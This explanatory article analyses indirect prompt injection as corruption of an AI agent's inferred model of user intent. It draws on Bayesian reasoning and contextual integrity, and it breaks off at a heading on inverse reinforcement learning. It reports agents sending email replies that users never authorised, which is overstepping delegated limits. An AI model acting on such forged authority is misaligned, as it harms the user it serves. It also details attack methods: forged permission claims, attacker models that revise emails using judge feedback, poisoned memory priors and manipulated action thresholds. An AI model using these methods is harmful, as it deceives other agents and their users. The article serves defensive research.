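# Attacks on an AI agent's model of what its user intends

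## What is an agent's model of its user's intent, and how can it be corrupted?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone by using tools. It might search the web, read and send email, edit files or book a hotel room. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, lists as principals Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model and the people who use those products. When there is only one principal, "the user" is a plainer name.

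Before each step, the model reads one long text, its context. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for agents under attack, splits the context into four parts: standing instructions from the developer, the user's request, the agent's own earlier messages and proposed actions, and everything that has come in from the environment. Text from the environment reaches the agent by many routes, or channels, such as emails, group chats, files and web pages. A text's provenance includes both its channel and its author, and the channel's owner often didn't write the text. For example, a user's inbox belongs to her, but other people wrote most of what is in it.

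In indirect prompt injection, a third party exploits this arrangement by planting text in material the agent will read, hoping to make the agent do something the user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the practice to phishing. The planted text is illegitimate because its source has no authority over the user's task. A web page's author may decide what the page contains, and a tool provider may decide what data the tool returns, but as *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out, neither has the right to redefine the task. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) define planted content as an attack when it attempts to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. By this definition, a statement of fact can be an injection even if it contains no instruction.

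Attackers have moved away from giving orders. Early attacks could be as crude as adding a command for AI agents to a Wikipedia article. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks now look more like social engineering, which means tricking people into granting access they should refuse. One email that outside researchers reported in 2025 falsely claimed that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to process employee records. It worked in half of the tests, in which the user had asked for wide-ranging research on the day's emails. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

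### Why the agent has to guess

No agent knows exactly what its user wants, because people say very little when they ask for things. This is why a false claim of permission can affect an agent. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives everyday examples of what people leave unsaid. Someone who tells an agent to delete old documents to free up space does not want it to delete the only copy of a current project. Someone who asks it to forward a project thread to a new vendor expects it to remove the internal remarks about pricing first.

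Longer instructions would still leave out part of what a user wants. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish between what a user asks for, the goal behind the request, and "background desiderata", which are standards the user expects the work to meet but might not mention even if asked to spell out her goals. For example, a programmer who wants a bug fixed presumably wants the fix in the language she is already using. The agent has to infer such standards if the user would not think to list them.

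*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when the request and the available context together do not determine the sequence of actions the user intends. The same words can therefore be vague in one setting and exact in another. *ACCORD* (2026) discusses an instruction about items in an online shop whose wording leaves open which items the user means, though the state of her shopping cart settles it. An agent needs such context to work out what the user wants, but strangers can also write to that context.

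Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested how well agents infer unstated requirements by running 16 models through 205 simulated tasks modelled on phone automation, with another language model simulating the phone. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. They made the benchmark hard by keeping only tasks that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed, and by counting a single missed requirement as failure. Newer models have since come out. The result is good evidence that capable models can miss what users leave unsaid, but it is not a reliable guide to how often they do so in ordinary use.

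Developers want their models to make these inferences. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that models must go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand human intentions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people want. But Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so substitutes its judgement for theirs. Askell and Carlsmith similarly say that a model should find the most plausible reading, avoid piling up assumptions, and ask when the ambiguity is genuine.

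An agent of this kind has an intent model, an explicit or implicit belief about what its principal wants done and permits. Part of that belief concerns the delegation, the range of actions the principal has explicitly or implicitly authorised. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) observe that users usually delegate in casual, ambiguous language, which leaves the agent to infer much of that range.

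### Intent as a hidden variable

Probability theory has a standard way to describe this kind of guessing. Write $t$ for what the user wants, which the agent cannot observe directly. Write $e_1, \dots, e_n$ for the pieces of evidence in the context and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for their authors. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(t \mid e_1,\dots,e_n) \;\propto\; P(t)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(e_i \mid t, a_i).$$

The first factor, $P(t)$, is the prior probability that the user's intention is $t$, before this evidence came in. Each further factor is the probability that the author of a given text would have written it if the user's intention were $t$. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". To get the final probabilities, one calculates the right-hand side for every possible $t$ and scales the results so that they add up to one.

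With two candidate intentions, the new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one intention than under the other. Text that is equally probable under both has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged, however emphatic it is.

The product form assumes the items are independent given $t$ and the authors. Three emails that one person sends for one purpose violate that assumption, so an agent that multiplied a separate ratio for each email would count the same evidence three times.

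A language model need not compute any of this for Bayes' rule to be a useful standard for judging its behaviour. If an agent acts on a stranger's claim, one can ask what prior and likelihood ratio would have justified the action, and whether those numbers are defensible. Training rewards the model for producing suitable text and actions, and the rule is useful even if no one finds a prior stored in the network. Zhang and colleagues make a similar reservation about the six beliefs they say an attacker can target, including the agent's objective, its decision rules and its picture of the current state of the world. They note that these "need not be separate components inside the model".

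### The contract emails

Suppose a user asks her agent to summarize her contract emails. In one of them, the sender writes that the user has agreed to let the agent send replies. The agent has a tool for sending email. Should it send a reply?

Let $t$ have two values: she wants replies sent, or she does not. People who ask for a summary mostly want a summary, so put the prior that she wants replies sent at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

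Now suppose the agent reads the sentence as the user's own words. She would hardly ever write it unless she meant it, so a likelihood ratio of 20 is reasonable. The odds become 20 to 19, and the probability that she wants replies sent rises to about 51%.

Suppose instead that the agent attributes the sentence to someone who wants an answer from the user's office and would write the same thing whatever the user wants. The ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 5%. The wording is the same in both readings, so the results differ only because of who the agent thinks wrote it and what that person stood to gain.

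The ratio can also fall between these extremes. An honest colleague who had spoken to her would be more likely to write the sentence if it were true than if it were false, and a ratio of 3 would give a probability of about 14%. The agent therefore needs some idea of the author's honesty and motives to estimate the ratio, even when it knows that the author is not the user.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a similar case. They built 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in only one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the agent was authorized to act, for example by a company policy or an earlier agreement. In the other, it made no such claim. When the user had asked only for reading tasks such as a summary, the agent should not have replied to any of the emails. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, replied to 54.0% of those with the claim and 49.8% of those without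 it.

The false claim of authority added about four percentage points to an error rate that was already near one half. In Bayesian terms, the model behaved as if its prior for sending were far above 5%, or as if a request from a correspondent counted as much as one from the user. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because some of the neutral emails also mentioned that a reply from the assistant would be welcome. Either way, a defender who looked only for forged permissions would have missed most of this model's errors.

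The attack in the example does not require a break-in. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, describe the general pattern as a chain in which planted text produces a false belief, the false belief produces a harmful intention, and the action goes through because the agent already has the permission it needs. In the example, the user gave her agent an email tool but no reason to use it today. As a remedy, Shi and colleagues propose labeling every belief with its source and having every plan list the beliefs it rests on.

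### Three points of attack

An attacker who wants the reply sent can target the agent's belief about who wrote the evidence, its prior about what the user wants, or the norms it uses to judge what it may do.

**Authorship.** If the agent credits the user with words that someone else wrote, the ratio in the example rises from 1 to 20. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured how reliably an attacker can cause this error. They had one language model write emails to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had authorised only reading, and revise them based on the agent's responses. Each of 150 scenarios got three runs of up to fifteen emails, and a run stopped once the agent sent a reply. An attack success rate is ordinarily the share of attempts that succeed, but they counted a whole scenario as a success if any one email worked. Measured this way, the rate was 96.7%, compared with 0.67%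 for unrevised emails. Most often the agent had attributed to the user a permission she never gave. In one documented case, the agent flagged the plain version of an email as an injection but treated the revised version as an explicit statement by the user.

The attacker in this study could read the agent's standing instructions, which is an unusual advantage. It also made many attempts, though the first email already succeeded in 61.4% of cases. The best emails also worked on other companies' models without further tailoring, at rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

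**The prior held in memory.** Many agents keep notes on their users between sessions, and those notes help to set $P(t)$ before the first email arrives. If a false stored preference raises the prior in the example from 5% to 30%, the honest-sounding colleague's sentence, with its likelihood ratio of 3, raises the probability to 56% instead of 14%. The agent can then reach the wrong answer even if it correctly identifies every author in the current session.

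Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how earlier requests affect an agent's compliance when there is no attacker. They wrote 300 scenarios in which a user lets the agent handle certain requests from another person, who then asks for something outside that range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time when there were no earlier requests, and 7.0% of the time after a series of legitimate requests had shown what the arrangement covered. GPT-5.4's compliance fell less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. They also suggest that someone who shapes the early exchanges could make an agent less strict, which is plausible given these results, but the experiment did not test it.

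**Norms.** An agent also needs a threshold for how sure it must be before it acts, and an attacker can corrupt this threshold without changing the agent's belief about what the user wants. If an unwanted reply does nine times the damage of a missing one, the agent should send a reply only when it is more than 90% sure the user wants one, so the 51% from the misread email is far too low. But an attacker can shift the threshold, for instance by presenting the reply as a formality and silence as a disaster. If the agent came to regard a missing reply as 25 times worse than an unwanted one, it would send at any probability above 4%, including the original, uncorrupted 5%.

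Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried to isolate this kind of persuasion by forbidding their attacking model to invent quotations or prior agreements. The attacks rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but their success rate reached 79.0% against GPT-5.2. The attacking model kept breaking the rule, so the researchers treat the result as qualitative.

Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. In 90 simulated workplace and marketplace cases, they kept the task, the attacker and the harmful outcome the same and changed only which belief the planted text addressed. Averaged over five models with no defence, attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time when the text only told the agent what outcome to pursue, and 21.2% when it misstated the rule governing the decision. Combining several kinds of false reason in one message raised the rate only slightly further, to 21.8%.

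## Why treat prompt injection as an attack on inference rather than on obedience?

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to how a language model takes in text. Conventional software keeps code strictly apart from data, but an agent's context mixes instructions and data with no enforced boundary, so the model can mistake a sentence in an email for part of its instructions. People who build defences usually describe prompt injection instead as misplaced obedience, meaning that the agent followed an order from someone with no right to give one.

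Choi and colleagues put this in symbols. Let $M(I, D)$ be what the model does when it receives instructions $I$ and data $D$, and let $d$ be text that an attacker adds to the data. An instruction injection works when

$$M(I,\; D \,\|\, d) \;\approx\; M(I \,\|\, d,\; D),$$

where $X \,\|\, d$ stands for the text $X$ with $d$ inserted. In other words, the model behaves almost as it would if the attacker's text had stood among its instructions.

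The remedy that fits this diagnosis is instruction-data separation, in which the agent takes instructions only from trusted text and treats all other text as information. OpenAI included such a rule in the first version of its Model Spec. Mowshowitz's earlier commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the passage, which covers instructions inside quoted text and tool results. Some defenders apply the rule with classifiers that scan incoming text for instructions. Others train the model to give tool results less weight, or enforce the separation in the software around the model.

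On the inference view, the agent formed a false belief about what its user wants and acted on it. The agent in the contract-email example could be perfectly obedient and still send the reply, because it mistook a stranger's sentence for good evidence of the user's wishes. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian defend a version of this view, calling injection "a judgment problem rather than a data-instruction separation one".

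### Where the predictions differ

When the planted text is a plain order, the two views are hard to tell apart because the agent's action is the same under both. An agent that follows the order may have obeyed the wrong person, or it may have wrongly concluded that its user would want the order followed.

A false claim that contains no order is a better test than an order of whether injection exploits obedience or inference. An agent that never takes orders from emails is safe if injection is misplaced obedience, but it is still exposed if injection is false inference, because a lie about what the user agreed to can change its conclusion without telling it to do anything.

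The views also differ on outside text that should change what the agent does. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an emailed request for a travel refund, with a note that the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should process the refund depends on whether she really did. If she did, a system that lets no outside text affect its actions will wrongly hold up the refund. In terms of Bayes' rule, such a system assigns a likelihood ratio of 1 to every email, whether or not its claims are true.

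A defender of separation can reply that the rule only stops outside text from commanding the agent, and that an approval may still inform it. But a forged approval could then mislead the agent about what it is allowed to do. The wording of the first Model Spec lets outside text inform the agent in this way. Guaranteed protection against forged approvals would need a stricter rule that gives outside text no influence on the agent's actions, which would also block real approvals. Much of the disagreement between the two views is about whether users could tolerate that rule.

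Even when the user gives a direct order, the agent can need outside text to carry it out. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test cases, the user asks the agent to go through her legal correspondence and confirm receipt of finalised contracts. The agent must decide which contracts are final, and its only evidence is the emails. A correspondent who falsely says a contract is final will get his confirmation without giving the agent an order or claiming any permission.

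Separation is still useful. Choi and colleagues found that overt instruction injection succeeded between 0.0% and 0.7% of the time against the best agent defences. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves accept that the approach is justified for simple uses. When engineers enforce separation in software, they can also check that text from a web page never reached the part of the program that selects actions, whereas nobody can check in the same way that a model will detect every lie. However, attacks that pass untrusted data off as trusted data still succeeded in up to 50.0% of Choi and colleagues' trials against the same kind of defence.

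Some injections probably do work through plain obedience. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, planted text sometimes worked even when it gave no false reason and only named the outcome to pursue. If supporters of the inference view explained every case by saying the agent must have inferred that its user wanted the outcome, no experiment could count against their view. It is more useful to claim only that many attacks, including the ones that separation misses, work by changing what the agent believes its user wants.

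### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build their account on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. Under this theory, whether it is acceptable to share information depends on the norms of the setting as well as the content. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec uses the same term. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports the Spec's example of a user who once told the model that she is pregnant. The model must not reveal this in a draft message to her colleagues, though it might properly mention it in a private answer to her, because the recipient is different.

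A norm in this theory has five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the subject (the person the information is about), the information type and the transmission principle (the condition that permits the flow, such as consent or a legal duty). Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the scheme from disclosures to actions in general. They treat an action as a flow from whoever requests it, through the agent, to whoever it affects.

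| Parameter | Question about the agent's action | Answer in the contract-email example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request? | The correspondent, though the email credits the user with permission |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The correspondent |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The user's, and those of anyone else the contract concerns |
| Information type | What action or data does the request call for? | A reply, with whatever it reveals about the contract |
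| Transmission principle | On whose authority would the agent act? | The user's, and she asked only for a summary |

On this account, an attacker supplies a false value for one of the parameters, choosing it so that the action would be appropriate if the value were true. Overt commands also fit this description. An attacker who disguises a message as a system notice gives a false sender, and one who demands that the agent set aside earlier instructions claims authority they don't have.

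The scheme also catches problems that a check on authorship would miss. Suppose the user has let a colleague request replies on her behalf, and the colleague asks for one that quotes another client's terms. The request does come from the colleague, and he is allowed to request replies, but the information is about another client, who has not agreed to share it.

Contextual integrity does not tell an agent how sure it should be about each parameter. Probability theory can supply this. Let $\theta$ stand for one complete set of answers to the five questions, and let $\mathrm{ok}(\theta, a)$ be 1 if the norms permit action $a$ given those answers and 0 if they do not. Then

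$$P(a \text{ is appropriate} \mid e) \;=\; \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid e)\,\mathrm{ok}(\theta, a),$$

where $e$ is everything the agent has read. In the contract emails, the only real doubt is whether the user gave permission, so the sum reduces to the probability that she did. An attacker can raise the total by making false answers look probable. He can also work on the agent's version of $\mathrm{ok}$, by arguing that the norms permit more than they do.

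The formula takes the correct norms as given, which is a large assumption. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that reasonable people disagree about norms and that norms differ between organisations and cultures. They avoid this problem in their experiments by using cases they consider clear.

### The paired emails

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also used their paired emails, with and without a false claim of authority, to test two common defences. They first ran all 8,400 emails through Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, classifiers from Meta that score a text for signs of injection.

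They measured the classifiers by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\big),$$

with ties counting half. Here $x^{+}$ is an email that makes the false claim, $x^{-}$ is a neutral one and $s$ is the classifier's score. A perfect classifier gets 1 and a coin toss gets 0.5. Prompt Guard got 0.43, so it more often gave the higher score to the neutral email. Prompt Guard 2 got 0.59.

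The researchers deliberately made the test hard. They told the model that wrote the emails to avoid the stock phrases of prompt injection and to mention an assistant or an automated reply in both versions. A classifier trained on claims of authorisation would probably do better than these two, but it would flag real approvals along with forged ones because its input includes only the email, not what the user said. An agent might need to answer an email for one user but ignore the same email for another.

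Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian next tested training as a defence. They compared Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign-70B, a version that Sizhe Chen and colleagues fine-tuned in 2025 to resist prompt injection. They gave each model every email twice, once with a read-only request such as a summary and once with a request that authorised replies. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model sent an email.

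| Model | Read-only, neutral email | Read-only, false claim | Replies authorised, neutral email | Replies authorised, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8 | 54.0 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1 | 88.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

The researchers count any reply to a read-only request as an error, so SecAlign, the model trained against injection, did far worse than the base model. Greater susceptibility to the false claim doesn't explain the gap, because the claim raised SecAlign's send rate by 3.1 percentage points and the base model's by 4.2. SecAlign had largely lost its sensitivity to the user's request. On the emails with the false claim, switching from a read-only request to one that authorised replies raised the base model's send rate by 43.7 points and SecAlign's by only 11.6.

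Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. The training may have taught SecAlign to react only to the surface patterns of injection. It may also have been designed for a simpler setting, in which no outside text should ever lead to action, and so clashed with the conditional permissions in the agent's standing instructions.

Those standing instructions probably raised all the numbers. They told the agent to send appropriate emails without asking the user first, and listed common norms of communication among the things that make a reply appropriate. An agent could reasonably conclude that courtesy justifies a short acknowledgement to a contracts department. The error rates for read-only requests are therefore less clear-cut than a correct answer of 0% implies. The comparison between the two models is more reliable because both had the same instructions.

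A further test used LLMail-Inject, a public collection of about 4,300 injections that people had written and hidden in ordinary emails. The agent had to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent any unauthorised emails, so the training could not improve on the base model's resistance to these attacks. But Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections, while SecAlign flagged only 54.6%. A user would want to know that someone is trying to manipulate her agent, and training the model to disregard planted text seems to have made it worse at warning her.

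### An attacker that revises its emails

Llama's results are a poor guide to stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the same standing instructions, could usually tell that a claim of permission came from the correspondent, not the user. But the attack success rate against it rose from 0.67% to 96.7% when Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian let an attacking model revise the emails.

Repetition accounts for part of this increase. The attacker had up to 45 emails per scenario, and if each had an independent 7% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 96% of the time. But the opening email alone worked in most cases, so the agent's judgement was much weaker than a 7% success rate per email would suggest. The standing instructions also prevented the agent from asking the user whether she had given permission, a safeguard that a real product might have.

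The researchers had forbidden the attacker to give the agent direct commands or use known injection phrases. After each email, a separate judging model recorded whether the agent had treated the claim of permission as the user's own statement or as the sender's report of one, and the attacker used this feedback to write its next attempt. The emails also worked on other models, which strings of optimised nonsense text often fail to do. This suggests that the emails exploited something common to how the models interpret correspondence.

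Supporters of the inference view can point out that the agent did what the attacker wanted without being ordered to. Supporters of the obedience view can reasonably reply that the agent mistook text from an email for a statement by its user, and that a strict boundary between channels would have prevented that mistake. The attack also looks like an ordinary instruction injection under Choi and colleagues' formula, since the agent acted as though the attacker's sentence were part of the user's request.

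I think the experiment is stronger evidence about defences than about which view is right.

A model that judges authorship well on ordinary emails can still fail against an adversary who keeps trying, so judgement alone is a poor security boundary. A strict boundary between channels would have stopped this attack, but it would also have discarded a real message in which the user told a colleague that her assistant could confirm.

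### Instructions as evidence

The companies that train these models draw on both views. The April 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) listed malicious instructions hidden in a website under "misaligned goals", along with misunderstood tasks, such as an assistant deleting every file when its user asks it to clean up her desktop. This grouping fits the inference view, since in both cases the assistant pursues an objective that its user does not have. But the remedy began with following the chain of command, OpenAI's system for deciding which instructions apply, which fits the obedience view. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 version makes third-party manipulation a separate risk category.

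The new version also changes how OpenAI treats instructions. They are now ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, which makes an instruction a kind of evidence whose weight depends on who gave it. A user's order to send a reply is excellent evidence that she wants one sent. The same order from a stranger is excellent evidence of what the stranger wants, but almost no evidence of what the user wants. An agent that reasoned this way would have grounds to ignore the stranger even without a special rule against obeying him.

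Mowshowitz describes the Spec's long discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions, which includes considering other evidence about what their source wants. The drawback is that an attacker may be able to supply some of that evidence.

OpenAI has set limits on such inferences. KIberblick reports that preferences inferred from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank, and that the model should distinguish what a user said from what it concluded. These limits protect a user who has told her agent not to send replies. They offer less protection to the user in the contract-email example, who asked for a summary and didn't mention replies, because an inferred permission to reply doesn't contradict anything she said. If the agent mistakes a correspondent's claim for her own words, it won't recognize the claim as an inference.

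One of the Spec's examples does not depend on authorship. An agent that pays invoices automatically should check with the user before paying if the bank details have changed. The change itself is reason to ask, so the agent does not have to decide whether the new details are fraudulent. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and teach little about hard cases. A routine request to acknowledge a contract has no warning sign as familiar or obvious as changed bank details.

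Anthropic's constitution contains a version of instruction-data separation. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should treat instructions from anyone who is not a principal as information, not as directives. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not simply follow them, but it should consider their presence when deciding how to act on its principals' guidance. The email's author therefore has no authority over Claude, but Claude must still work out what the email implies about the user's situation, and a false statement in the email could mislead it.

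The constitution generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but it acknowledges that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate. It considers rules most appropriate where errors would be very harmful, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Prompt injection can meet all three conditions. The constitution's own criteria therefore provide a good case for some firm rules about what outside text can authorise, even for a model that otherwise relies on judgement.

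Both documents describe what the companies aim for. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Defending a belief about the user

If the attacker's target is the agent's belief about what its user intends, a defender has to decide how much a text should change that belief, given who wrote it. Checking the text for instructions is not enough to decide this. A detector would also need the user's request and information about where the text came from, but the two Prompt Guard classifiers were given only the email.

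Tests of defences would also have to change. An agent that never sends email resists every attempt to make it send one, but is useless to someone who wants her correspondence handled. Tests therefore need to include both real and forged approvals, and should count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful actions. SecAlign's perfect record on LLMail-Inject did not predict how often it would exceed a read-only request in the paired emails.

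Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose training models on pairs of scenarios that look alike but differ in what the user has delegated, so that a model can do well only by attending to the delegation. This might well have helped Llama, which often replied regardless of what the user had asked for. It would less obviously help Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already handled the unrevised emails almost perfectly and failed only when the attacker adapted. Training against an attacker that also adapts would be a more relevant test.

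They also suggest adding software that checks claims, for instance by looking up whether the department head approved the refund. The agent can then rely on a record that the sender did not write instead of guessing whether the sender is honest. This works only for claims that have a record, and they prove that when an agent cannot distinguish a real approval from a forged one, no policy can avoid both wrongful actions and wrongful refusals.

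How strictly to separate instructions from data therefore depends on the task. A user who wants a summary of her inbox loses little if no email can trigger a reply, because she can always ask for one herself. But the job of the agent that handles travel refunds is largely to act on what other people write, so its designers have to decide whose statements it should accept as true and how much evidence it should require before it pays.

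## What happens to inverse reinforcement learning when some demonstrations are hostile?

Inverse reinforcement learning takes records of someone's behaviour, called demonstrations, and infers the goals that would explain them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for it in 2000. A record of how a user has handled her inbox is a set of demonstrations, and an attacker who adds false entries to it is attacking the inference. Agents built on language models don't literally run these algorithms, but the algorithms are simple enough that researchers can calculate how much harm a given share of false demonstrations does, which nobody can yet do for a language model.

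### From behaviour to reward

*Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations* (Alipanah, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, builds the method up from a Markov decision process, a model of someone making a series of choices. At each step the world is in a state $s$, the person takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory $\tau$ is one complete run of states and actions. The reward $R(s,a)$ measures how much the person values taking action $a$ in state $s$. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer this reward from the person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward and looks for a policy that collects as much of it as possible.

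To make the search manageable, researchers usually describe each choice by a short list of features $\phi(s,a)$ and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$R(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a).$$

For a driver, the features might be speed, distance to the car ahead and position in the lane. For someone answering email, they might be whether she replied the same day and whether she shared anything outside the company. The learner has to find the weights $w$, which represent how much she cares about each feature.

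The feature expectations of a policy are the average totals of each feature over a run:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Because the reward is a weighted sum, a policy's value (its expected total reward) is $V(\pi) = w^\top \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value to her, whatever her weights are. A learner that matches her feature expectations does as well as she does, even if it has the weights wrong.

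Many different policies can produce the same averages. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 that the learner should choose the one that is otherwise as random as possible, so that it assumes nothing the data do not support. This is the maximum-entropy method, and it makes the probability of a trajectory grow exponentially with its reward:

$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp\!\big(w^\top \phi(\tau)\big)}{Z(w)}.$$

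Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the sum of the features along the trajectory, and $Z(w)$ scales the probabilities so they add up to one. Under this model, good trajectories are likely but occasional mistakes are possible, so a few clumsy demonstrations do not invalidate the inference.

The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and works out the policy they imply. It then compares that policy's feature expectations with the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$, and adds a fraction of the difference to the weights. If the user replies on the same day more often than the current policy does, the weight on same-day replies goes up. The algorithm repeats these steps until the two sets of feature expectations agree closely.

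The demonstrations affect the result only through the average $\mu_E$, and one supplied by someone else counts towards it as much as a genuine one.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Honest demonstrations also leave the reward uncertain. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything the user might do. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which actions are best. One can also pick any function $\Phi$ of the state and add its change at each step to the reward:

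$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts the future. Over a run the additions cancel except at the ends, and the same policies remain optimal.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a more serious ambiguity that appears when the learner doesn't assume people are good at getting what they want. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The planner $p$ turns her reward $R$ into a policy, and includes all her skill, biases and bad habits. The learner observes only the policy, $p(R)$. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy.

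Suppose a user archives every newsletter unread. She may dislike newsletters and be acting sensibly, love them and always do the opposite of what would please her, or have no preference and archive them out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer will not show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy the agent adopts, its loss is at least half the maximum possible under some reward that fits the evidence.

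The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that preferring shorter programs doesn't help. The pair $(-p, -R)$, a person with the opposite goals who pursues them backwards, needs a program only slightly longer than $(p, R)$, because reversing both parts takes very little code. The "habit" explanation is close to the shortest of all. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that gives the sensible explanation the shortest code. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, mainly because an accurate account of human bias would need so much detail.

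People nevertheless infer each other's preferences routinely and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they did not learn from observation alone. An agent needs similar assumptions. If other people can add to or alter its evidence, it also needs a way to decide whose behaviour it is observing. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this problem by assuming that their learner knows a single human's policy perfectly.

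### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the human is a partner. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameter $\theta$ that determines it. Researchers now call this an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. That belief is an explicit model of the human's intent, so anyone who can change it can change what the robot does.

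They illustrate the game with office supplies. A person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she considers only her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot then estimates $\theta$ at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign that she values the two almost equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own output but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

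Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to a user who acts as though no robot were there. The assistance game improves on it by letting the user teach the robot, but only if the robot sees what she really did. In the formal definition, each player observes the other's actions directly and there is no third player. Suppose instead that a stranger can alter the record of her actions. With $\theta = 0.9$, a paperclip is worth 0.9 to her and a staple 0.1. She makes two paperclips, but the stranger changes the record to show two staples. The robot then makes 90 staples, worth 9 to her, when it could have made 90 paperclips, worth 81. It reasons correctly from the record but wrongly believes that the record shows what she did.

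Later work keeps the cooperative assumption. *AssistanceZero* (2025) retained the shared reward and aimed to scale up assistance games, which researchers had previously tried with about ten or fewer possible reward parameters. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for problems in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) measures success against the best joint policy of two agents with a common objective. These advances are useful when the evidence really comes from the user.

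### Hiding a goal and forging one

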